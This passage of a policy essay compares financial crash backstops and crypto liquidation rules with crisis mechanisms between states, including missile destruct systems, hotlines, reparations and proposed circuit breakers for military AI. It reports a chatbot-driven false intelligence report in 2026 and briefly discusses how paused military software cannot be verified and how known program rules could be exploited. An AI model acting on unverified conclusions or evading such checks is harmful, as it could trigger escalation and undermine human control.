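A BrahMos is under power and steers itself throughout its flight, so engineers could in principle build one that accepts new orders on the way. A long-range ballistic missile is harder to stop. Its rockets burn for only the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space with no engine to turn it around. An intercontinental flight takes about 30 minutes, or about 15 from a submarine closer to the target, according to the Arms Control Association.

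The remaining way to stop a launched missile is to destroy it in flight. American test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. American forces did not put these explosives on missiles with nuclear warheads. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed that they should.

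Frankel, a physicist, pointed to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. If one of them launches a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, it must notify the other immediately and make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon. Frankel searched military and industry archives and questioned former senior officials, but he found no official study of how to meet this obligation.

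In Frankel's system, radar or satellites would detect the launch and alert a control centre. Someone with the authority to order a launch would decide whether this one was legitimate. If it was not, the centre would send a coded signal through satellites to the missile and tell the country under threat the missile's location and status. Frankel calculated that the satellite needed a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. The main costs would be the satellites and changes to the part of the missile that carries the warhead.

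The cheapest method would be to send a signal that disarms the warhead and let it fall. Frankel rejected relying on this alone because the target country would still see a missile coming and might fire back before it landed. That country has to be able to see that the danger is over. An ordinary explosion might not convince it, since a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion high above the earth would give off X-rays that the target country's satellites could detect, but a government would then have to prove its good faith by setting off a nuclear weapon in the middle of a crisis. Cruise missiles are easier, because a signal could disarm them, turn them towards an empty stretch of ocean and make them climb to where radar could follow them.

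The most serious objection to a device that destroys missiles in flight is that an enemy might learn the code and destroy missiles their owner had meant to fire. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says the US Strategic Air Command refused to add the device to its operational missiles for this reason. General Power argued that any way to recall or destroy missiles would allow knowledgeable agents to turn them into duds.

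To guard against guessing, Frankel proposed a random code of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations, and a missile that would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. Stealing the code is a bigger worry. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several centres, and adding a second code that permanently switches off the destruct device once a president has made an irreversible decision to launch. He conceded that nobody could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk".

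Retired submarine commanders also disliked the idea, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. But they preferred it to electronic locks that would stop them from firing without a code from higher command.

Another objection concerns false alarms. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, which would leave only a few minutes to decide whether the report was true. Frankel thought a destruct system would help, because leaders could launch some missiles and use the next 20 minutes or so to check. But leaders might also launch more readily if they believed they could cancel the launch, and might "play chicken" with missiles in flight. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested such behaviour. No leader had such a system in that time, though, so that history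 is weak evidence of how they would have used one. The other side would also be watching missiles approach for those 20 minutes, without knowing whether anyone would destroy them.

Others prefer controls before launch. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force designs its safeguards so that blocking a launch is far easier than enabling one. Such controls are cheaper and leave no code for an enemy to steal, but they cannot prevent a launch that the proper authorities order because they believe a false alarm.

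A destruct system would help with such a launch only if those authorities realised their mistake in time. The same is true if a faithful delegate launches exactly as instructed, because nothing would look unauthorised and the commanders would have to notice that their own instructions had gone wrong. Short flight times would also make a destruct system less useful. A missile from India could reach Pakistan's capital in five to ten minutes, according to Scientific American, which leaves far less time for checking than the half hour a missile takes between Russia and the United States.

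### A Chinese ship in 2026

American forces reportedly caught a different kind of mistake before anyone fired. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that a false intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

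Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more detail from CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. According to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

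Much of this account is unconfirmed. It comes entirely from four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The origin of the error is also slightly uncertain, because Hindustan Times attributes the mistaken identification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst.

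One source claimed that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. Iran Front Page's *US Stormed Cargo Ship Travelling From China To Iran* relays a Wall Street Journal story that American forces had boarded a cargo ship on that route in November 2025, seized some of the cargo and let the ship sail on. No war followed. A boarding is partly reversible, since the boarding party can leave and return the cargo with an apology, but not if the crew resists and somebody dies.

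If the account is accurate, the operation could still be cancelled when the error was found, like a mistaken order that a broker withdraws before anyone fills it. The American military had to find the mistake itself, since no outside body could halt the operation. It had time because ships are slow and a boarding takes preparation. A similar false report about an incoming missile would have left only minutes to check it.

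### Secrets, trust and public threats

Political harm can outlast physical repairs. When the BrahMos crashed, its debris lay in Pakistan, and Clary noted that no state would want an opponent to examine its advanced technology in this way. Even if Pakistan had sent back every fragment, it would have kept whatever it had learned. Markets have a mild version of this problem. If an exchange cancels a large sale, the seller gets the shares back, but competitors know that somebody wanted to sell.

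Lost trust can in principle be regained, but no single act restores it. Rowe warned that even an attack that only displays false error messages does lasting harm, because its victims may distrust their computers for a long time. A study described in War on the Rocks examined the political reactions to Stuxnet and to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. After such shocks, people may use the internet less, firms may reduce their exposure even at the cost of profit, and governments may build up national networks at the expense of the global one. A government that has paid for a separate network is unlikely to switch back just because it is assured that the attacks have stopped.

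Public threats are hard to withdraw for a similar reason. A leader can quietly drop a private threat, but voters and the rival will notice if a public one is dropped. In April 2025, after an attack for which Pakistan denied responsibility, India said it would suspend a treaty on shared rivers. Pakistan said it would respond with "full force across the complete spectrum of national power", which many took as a hint at nuclear weapons. India's government, under growing pressure at home to retaliate, launched air strikes on 6 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. After these statements, neither government could easily have returned to its earlier position.

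A public statement can also make restraint easier. The day after the missile landed in 2022, Pakistan's military told reporters that it was unarmed and left India to explain the launch. That statement would have made it much harder for Pakistan to justify firing back.

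## What states have in place of an exchange and a regulator

When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, nobody could have ordered Pakistan to hold its fire or made India pay for the damage. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean this absence of any authority above states, rather than disorder.

### Anarchy and its critics

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Citizens live under police, courts and ministries, but he wrote that among states "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey". A state that misjudges its neighbour has no higher authority to turn to, so even a peaceful state must keep watching what others could do to it. Waltz accepted that states trade and cooperate, but he thought they limit both because each worries that a bargain will help the other side more.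 By this reasoning, two rivals could fail to agree on a ceasefire that would benefit both, if either expected the other to gain more.

Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that rules can shape what states do even when nobody enforces them. Institutions make it easier to negotiate and help governments find out whether others are keeping their word. A government that expects to deal with the same partners for decades also has reason to keep promises it would otherwise break. Keohane drew his evidence mostly from trade, money and oil among rich countries. The argument is weaker in a military crisis, where a state that trusts the wrong promise may not get another chance.

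David Lake went further in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) and argued that some states do accept another's authority. A weaker state lets a stronger one decide certain matters in return for protection. Lake found that states under American authority spend less on defence and more often join American wars. A dominant state can sometimes force its dependents to stop fighting. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States refused to help support the pound until they agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew. But neither the United States nor China accepts anyone else's authority.

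### Orders without police

On paper, the United Nations Security Council comes closest to a regulator. Member states have promised in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. But the Council has no army. The Charter's drafters expected members to set troops aside for it under special agreements, and no state ever signed one, so the Council depends on members to volunteer forces.

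Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Iraq stayed for almost seven months, until a coalition of volunteer states led by the United States drove it out with the Council's authorisation. No such coalition formed to stop North Korea's nuclear tests. The Council demanded in October 2006 that North Korea conduct no further tests, but it had carried out five more by 2017.

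The Council cannot even give such an order to Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, because each can veto it. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven of the fifteen members voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia's single vote defeated the resolution. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, found that the United States had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the ruling, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

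If an exchange had the UN Security Council's veto rule, each of its five largest traders could block any halt to its own trading. Without the veto, the Council could vote to use force against a nuclear power and start the kind of war it exists to prevent. But the veto also exempts the states whose automated forces could do the most damage from any Council order to stop.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

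Rivals can still agree in advance on how they will talk and behave in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried typed text rather than speech, which gave translators time and reduced the risk of mishearing.

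On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. An American carrier sent aircraft, which the Soviet navy could have taken for an attack on Egypt, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten action, including military action, if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline can carry a threat as quickly as a reassurance, and either way the other side learns sooner what its rival intends.

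A hotline is no help if one side stays silent, as India reportedly did in 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, governs how their ships behave near each other. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing vessels. They must keep clear of each other and signal what they are about to do. Naval attachés exchange information after a collision, and officers from both sides meet every year to review complaints.

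The agreement is mostly preventive, since its rules forbid gestures that look like the start of an attack. The annual meetings come closer to a backstop, because they let the navies deal with a collision before politicians make an issue of it. No third party judges breaches, but a captain can see one from the bridge and respond in kind, which gives both navies a reason to comply. The agreement could not settle disputes about the law itself. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and where the United States insisted on a right of passage.

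Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). A rule against aiming at passing ships is easy to write into a program's instructions, and a program that follows its instructions might keep the rule more reliably than an angry captain would. But a rival that knew the exact rule would know how close it could come without provoking a response.

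### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert channel for AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The announcement did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

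Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position Waltz would have expected from a powerful state.

Two months later the channel was still largely a promise. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no starting date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

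Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi as saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

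Bessent's word "major" excludes smaller actions. If a ship's defence system shoots down one aircraft, that is probably not a major operation, although the response to it might be.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely reason to use the channel was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, suggested another, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and said that news of an incident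 affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

An AI delegate that follows its instructions fits poorly into these categories. If a defence system shoots down a transport aircraft exactly as its commanders instructed, no AI has escaped control and nobody has planned an attack. The commanders may think their system worked. It is unclear whether they would report the event over a channel for AI incidents, or whether anyone would recognise it as an AI incident in time.

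### Paying for the damage

States have a longer record of paying compensation, which can wait until the fighting ends. The legal standard comes from a case about a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland took from its German owners in 1922. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The state at fault must return what it took or, if it cannot, pay its value, and must also cover any remaining loss.

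Germany and Poland agreed that the factory could not be restored to what it had been, which left only compensation in dispute. They settled before the court set an amount. The court could hear the case only because both countries had accepted its authority in an earlier treaty. International courts still depend on this kind of consent.

A state may also pay compensation without admitting wrongdoing. On 3 July 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims while denying any legal liability. The families were to receive $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The payment came more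 than seven years after the shooting, so it cannot explain why the shooting did not lead to a wider war between the two countries.

Iraq had much less choice after its defeat in Kuwait. In 1991 the Security Council held it liable for the losses its invasion had caused and set up the UN Compensation Commission to pay compensation from Iraqi oil revenue. The commission first took up to 30 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted exports, and later a smaller share. Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims for $352.5 billion, and the commission awarded $52.4 billion, roughly 15 per cent. It paid individuals before companies and governments. Claimants could receive a fixed $2,500 each for a death in the family, up to $10,000 per family, without proving the size of their loss. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022. The scheme needed a defeated state, an export that others could control,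 and five permanent members of the Security Council willing to let it go ahead.

The arrangement that looks most like a clearinghouse came out of the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Under the agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981, Iran got much of its money back, and $1 billion of it went into an account at a Dutch bank. A tribunal in The Hague, with three Iranian, three American and three neutral judges, decided claims and used the account to pay Americans who won. Iran promised to replenish the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

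The account worked much like margin, because American claimants did not have to chase Iran for payment. They eventually received more than $2 billion. But the United States already held the money when Iran agreed to deposit it, and the deposit was part of a bargain that released the rest. In the 1990s Iran let the balance fall below the minimum. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that this broke the agreement, but it could not take the missing money from Iran.

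In Ukraine's case, Russian assets have been frozen, but Russia has neither agreed to compensation nor been defeated. In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, set up a register where Ukrainians can record their losses from the war. In December 2025 more than thirty governments and the European Union signed a convention for a commission to assess the claims. The convention needed 25 ratifications to come into force, and it did not provide the money to pay awards. Earlier that year, the World Bank and its partners had estimated that reconstruction would cost $524 billion over a decade.

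The obvious source of funds is the roughly €210 billion of Russian central bank money that the European Union has frozen. European leaders discussed lending it to Ukraine, to be repaid from future reparations, but in December 2025 they decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Belgium, where most of the frozen money is held, feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court found the plan unlawful.

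The pool of money that can be frozen may also shrink. Russia had moved much of its reserves out of dollars before 2022, and other governments that fear a freeze can do the same. A state that expects a confrontation with the United States therefore has good reason to keep as little money as possible where a claims commission could reach it.

### Circuit breakers for armies

No claims body can stop an exchange of fire, and several writers have asked whether something like a trading halt could. Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, doubts it. Markets can halt trading when prices swing too far, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, but "there's no good way to do that in warfare".

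*Preventing a flash war*, written by an army battalion commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a circuit breaker for military AI. It would be triggered by an "escalation metric", a number that rises as more combatants join, new fronts open and the range of weapons widens. An arms treaty would require every state to build the breaker into its military AI. If the number rose too fast, autonomous weapons and the systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do next. The paper acknowledges that nobody has central control over a battlefield.

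The first difficulty is measurement. American exchanges all measure a fall against the same published index, but armies count with their own sensors. Suppose a treaty's circuit breaker trips when the number of drones in a battle doubles within ten minutes. One side counts a rise from 400 to 820, and its systems stop. The other side's sensors miss fifty of the drones, so it counts 770 and keeps fighting without breaking the treaty.

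Verification is harder still. *Preventing a flash war* cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but that organisation's inspectors examine stockpiles and factories, and they have months or years to do so. Paused software looks the same from outside as software that is waiting for a better moment. Observers can at least see whether weapons are firing. From 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe kept unarmed monitors in eastern Ukraine, who often recorded hundreds of ceasefire violations in a day. They could publish the numbers but could not stop the shooting, and the mission closed in 2022 after Russia refused to extend it.

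One side may also gain by continuing. In *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 Defense One essay, two countries' automated cyber defences respond to each other's attacks until people notice and want to stop. Without trust or a way to enforce a joint halt, whichever side stops first leaves itself open to attack.

In an invented example, neither side loses anything more if both stop, and each loses 10 if both continue. If only one stops, it loses 15 and the other gains 2. Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so an agreement to pause will fail unless something outside the fight changes the payoffs.

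Now suppose that a side loses 1 by firing on a paused rival, perhaps because allies object. Each side would then prefer to stop if it knew that the other had stopped. If p is the probability that the rival stops, a side that stops loses 15(1 − p) on average and a side that continues loses p + 10(1 − p), so stopping is better only when p is above five-sixths. If paused forces may still shoot down incoming missiles, so that a side that stops alone loses 11 instead of 15, stopping is better whenever p is above one half. A breaker that leaves defences running therefore needs much less trust. The proposal covers only offensive action, which helps, although the two sides would have to agree on which actions are offensive.

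A pause also lets an attacker keep what it has already gained. In one scenario in *Preventing a flash war*, Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan. If the breaker tripped after they landed, they would hold their ground while the defenders' autonomous weapons were barred from driving them out. *Preventing a flash war* acknowledges that aggressors might exploit the mechanism and suggests letting defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats to avoid a larger war, but a government facing invasion would probably reject that trade-off.

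A state can build a simpler breaker by itself, without a treaty or inspector, and it protects the rival as well. This breaker is a person who must approve an action, which the Defense One essay calls a "human circuit breaker". The essay's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983 a new warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he did not pass on the alarm, although his orders required it.

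People also fail in this role. The crew of the *Vincennes*, not a machine, decided to fire on the airliner within seven minutes of its take-off. They believed it was diving towards the ship, although the ship's own system showed it climbing. Keeping a person in charge also slows decisions, and a government may stop doing so if its rival does. Scharre recalled that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that made them badly, but faster.

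## Markets where the backstops are weak or missing

Currencies and cryptocurrencies trade without some of the backstops that protect people who buy and sell shares. Crashes in these markets are the closest available test of what backstops do, because nobody would remove a stock market's protections as an experiment. If the protections matter, crashes without them should be deeper, last longer, or leave the losses with different people.

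### Sterling after midnight

Currency trading has no central venue. Banks and trading firms deal directly with each other or through 60 to 70 electronic platforms. No rule requires these platforms to halt trading in a crisis, and firms that quote prices may stop whenever they like. There is also no complete record of trades, so BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the fullest account of that night, relies mainly on data from Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform for dealers, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the pound. Each normally handles 5 to 10 per cent of sterling trading.

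At about seven minutes past midnight in London, sterling fell from $1.26 to $1.2494 in eight seconds. Four seconds later the Chicago exchange paused its sterling futures for ten seconds, under a rule triggered by very fast price moves. At about the same time, the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply elsewhere. Another 19 seconds later the pound was at $1.20, and several platforms had run out of buy orders. The lowest trade on the Reuters platform came at 00:07:41, at $1.1491, almost 9 per cent below the starting price.

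The BIS found no single cause. Many customers had left stop-loss orders, and banks that deal in options had to sell more sterling as it fell, at whatever price they could get, to keep their risk steady. Twelve large dealers reported positions that could have required up to £3.5 billion of such sales during the fall, while only about £2 billion changed hands on the two venues in those ten minutes. A later Bank of England staff paper found that there were very many trades, most of them small, and that the last part of the fall was abnormal, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*.

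By 00:20 sterling had regained about three-quarters of its loss and stood 2.2 per cent below its starting price. It closed in London 1.7 per cent below the previous day. Nobody had halted the market as a whole. Sterling may have rebounded because the forced sellers had finished, since the dealers' need to sell levelled off at roughly the prices where sterling hit bottom.

The futures and the ordinary pound are nearly the same thing, so comparing them that night is close to comparing trading with and without a pause. Shortly after the first pause, the futures fell to $1.2217, a floor below which the exchange allowed no trades. They stayed there for two minutes, and the exchange then halted them for two more. They traded freely for only about forty seconds of the first five minutes. The floor and the halts kept futures traders from selling at prices as low as $1.15, but many who wanted to sell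 could not do so at all. By 00:20 futures and ordinary sterling had settled about the same distance below their starting prices, so there is no sign that the halts changed where the price ended up.

The halts in futures trading may even have made matters worse in the rest of the market. Some automated market makers use the futures price to check their own quotes, and buy or sell futures to offset their risk. They could do neither when futures trading stopped. The BIS thought the long halts might have added to the disorder, but could not separate the effect of the first pause from that of the steep fall just before it. It suspected that halts had the same effect on American shares on 24 August 2015, when they applied in only some parts of the market.

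Firms also had their own stops, which kept them out of the market for two minutes to half an hour. Many needed a manager's permission to start again, and some of the staff on duty at that hour had little experience of trading sterling. Several institutions told the BIS they were content to have stayed out, although they could have bought pounds very cheaply.

Those who sold near the bottom bore the losses. A customer with £100,000 and a stop-loss order at $1.24 might have sold at $1.16, receiving $8,000 less than expected, and then seen the pound return to about $1.23 within 15 minutes. No institution important to the whole financial system lost a material amount. Some sellers later had their trades cancelled or repriced, but only where the other party agreed or the contract provided for it.

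Dealers could not agree on what the lowest price had been, and told the BIS they feared that settling on a figure among themselves would break competition rules. The figure mattered because some options begin or end when a currency touches a set level. An option set to end at $1.15 would have ended if the Reuters price counted, but perhaps not if the dealer used another source.

Other currencies have recovered in much the same way. The New Zealand dollar fell about 10 per cent against the yen in two minutes in August 2015 and regained nearly all of it within 35 minutes. The South African rand fell about 8 per cent in ten minutes in January 2016 and regained three-quarters of that within four hours. The BIS could not identify a clear stabilising force in either case. The Swiss franc rose about 41 per cent in 20 minutes in January 2015, after Switzerland's central bank stopped holding it down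 against the euro. In that case, the central bank calmed the market by trading within a range of prices.

These episodes support the view that people looking for bargains usually bring prices back without much help. But a list of flash crashes will always make recovery look normal, because a collapse that never reversed would not count as one. The BIS warned that a future episode might move a market to a wrong price and leave it there.

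### Forced selling in crypto

The largest crypto crash on record began on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs. Bitcoin fell from $122,000 to roughly $105,000, and lower on some exchanges. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed $19.3 billion of positions belonging to more than 1.66 million traders, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin's $55K Crash Was Historic* (2026). Almost $17 billion of that was in bets on rising prices.

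The Block's *Binance to compensate some users after several markets depeg* gives the same total, from the data company CoinGlass. The total measures the size of the positions closed, not what traders lost, a distinction that EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Close Leveraged Positions When Margin Falls Short* (2026) also makes. If a trader deposits $1,000 to make a $10,000 bet and the position is closed, the total rises by $10,000, but the trader loses about $1,000.

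Most of these bets were perpetual futures. A perpetual future is a bet on a coin's price that never expires, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to the coin's. Some exchanges let customers bet up to 125 times their deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago (Chitra 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). At 125 times, a price move of 0.8 per cent against the customer uses up the whole deposit. Exchanges therefore liquidate, or close, a losing position before the deposit runs out.

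Each crypto exchange acts as its own clearinghouse, and no authority can halt them all at once. An exchange typically has an insurance fund for losses that traders' deposits do not cover. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, an article in the investment newsletter insights4vc, reports that Binance, the largest exchange, drew about $188 million from its fund during the crash. It adds that market makers withdrew and that technical failures kept many traders from adding collateral in time to save their positions.

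On Binance, three tokens that traders used as collateral fell far below their prices elsewhere. One of them, USDe, was supposed to be worth a dollar. Seward & Kissel, a law firm, pointed out that the price used came from a single source, and that an index drawn from several exchanges might have led to a different outcome. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* reports that Binance later argued that about 75 per cent of the day's liquidations came before the tokens' prices fell out of line. This would mean that the tariff news and heavy borrowing caused most of the liquidations, though Binance had an interest in that conclusion.

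The tokens' prices soon returned to normal. Bitcoin regained part of its fall within days, but by November 2026 cryptocurrencies as a whole had lost about $2.3 trillion since their peak in October 2025. Traders whose positions the exchange had closed at the bottom could not benefit from the rebound, and most who held on for a year lost money anyway.

### Closing the winners' positions

When deposits and insurance funds run out, crypto exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, closing winning positions to cover the losses of bankrupt ones. Suppose Lena deposits $1,000 and bets that a coin will rise, buying perpetual futures on 100 coins at $100 each. Sam also deposits $1,000 and takes the other side of her bet. Tom deposits $5,000 and also bets on a fall, for 100 coins, against a different trader who has plenty of money.

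Normally the exchange would sell Lena's position at about $91, while she still had $100. This time the price drops straight to $88 and nobody wants to buy. Lena has lost $1,200 and can pay only $1,000. Sam and Tom have each gained $1,200. The insurance fund is already empty, so the exchange is $200 short.

The exchange closes Sam's position against Lena's at $90, the price at which her deposit exactly covers her loss. Sam gets his deposit back with a profit of $1,000 instead of $1,200, which eliminates the shortfall. Tom keeps his full $1,200 profit and his position stays open. The exchange chose Sam because he had bet ten times his deposit, while Tom had bet only twice his. Most exchanges rank winners by multiplying their profit by their leverage, the size of the bet relative to the deposit.

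Sam may lose more than the $200. If he made the bet to protect coins he owned, he is now exposed to any further fall in their price. A nickel trader could be left similarly exposed in 2022, after the London exchange cancelled one side of a hedge.

A clearinghouse can also cut what it pays to winners, but only after exhausting its default waterfall. Its members are mostly large and can go to court before or after the money moves. On a crypto exchange, the program closes ordinary customers' positions at once and does not reopen them. The crypto exchange Huobi introduced the practice in 2015, and the ranking dates from 2016. Chitra estimates that exchanges using it handle well over 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures.

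Researchers know most about Hyperliquid because it publishes its rules and carries them out on a public record, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains. In twelve minutes on 10 October, Hyperliquid repeatedly used auto-deleveraging to close about $2.1 billion of positions in more than 19,000 wallets. Chitra estimates that bankrupt accounts had left a deficit of about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed to. An earlier version of the paper gave much larger figures, which Chitra revised after critics objected that exchanges cut only a trader's profit, not the deposit.

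These are estimates from public data, based on a reconstruction of what the winners would have had if the exchange had closed none of their positions. Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance overshot by more than Hyperliquid, but Binance doesn't publish comparable records, so outsiders can't check this account by account.

Chitra also proves that no rule for closing winners can at once keep an exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly. An exchange recovers fastest by taking the most from its biggest winners, who are often the customers that pay the most in fees. The standard ranking does badly on fairness because it can wipe out one trader's profit and leave a nearly identical trader's untouched. Under some reasonable assumptions, the fairest rule, which a few exchanges use, takes the same share of profit from everyone. In the example, the exchange would close half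 of Sam's position and half of Tom's at $90, and each would lose $100.

By the end of November 2025, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while Binance and another rival had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's harsh treatment of winners. They may be right, but other things also changed in those weeks.

*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) argues that the losses were predictable, because an exchange can see beforehand how few orders are waiting to absorb forced sales. If so, larger deposits or smaller positions would have prevented many of the losses, and exchanges would have relied less on the last-resort rule.

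According to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), Binance acknowledged "technical issues" and paid about $283 million to affected users. Two days later it promised another $300 million to people whose positions it had forcibly closed, plus $100 million in cheap loans for institutions. Datawallet reports a later total from Binance of just over $328 million credited to users. It is unclear how this total relates to the earlier sums, or whether any of the money went to traders whose winning positions Binance had closed.

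Binance did not cancel the trades. Yi He, one of its founders, said that people who had bought the mispriced tokens cheaply "earned them by staying up late" and could keep them. Binance paid some of the losers itself, whereas the London Metal Exchange had taken the winners' gains in 2022 to spare the losers. Binance's approach is better for people who buy in a crash, but it works only while the exchange has enough money and is willing to pay.

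In a smaller crash on 20 and 21 November 2026, bitcoin fell to $55,000, its lowest price in 26 months, and exchanges closed about $2.7 billion of positions in 24 hours, according to CryptoPotato. That is about 14 per cent of the 2025 record, although bitcoin was worth far less than it had been then. COINTURK's *Kripto piyasasında 24 saatte 1,09 milyar dolarlık tasfiye yaşandı* reported a total close to $3 billion on 20 August 2026. Bitcoin had lost about $31,000 over the six weeks before the November low, so many traders had probably lost or reduced their bets by then. The damage seems to depend more on how much traders have borrowed and how suddenly the price moves than on how far it falls.

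### Undoing a theft on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network with its own currency, ether, which no bank backs. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the ledger of who owns what. The operators who added new entries in 2016 were called miners. The software does not allow anyone to change an old entry.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on this network. About 11,000 investors had put in 12.7 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million and 14 per cent of all the ether in existence, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. On 17 June 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million. The fund let members split off with their share, but it paid them before recording the payment. The attacker's program used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the record changed.

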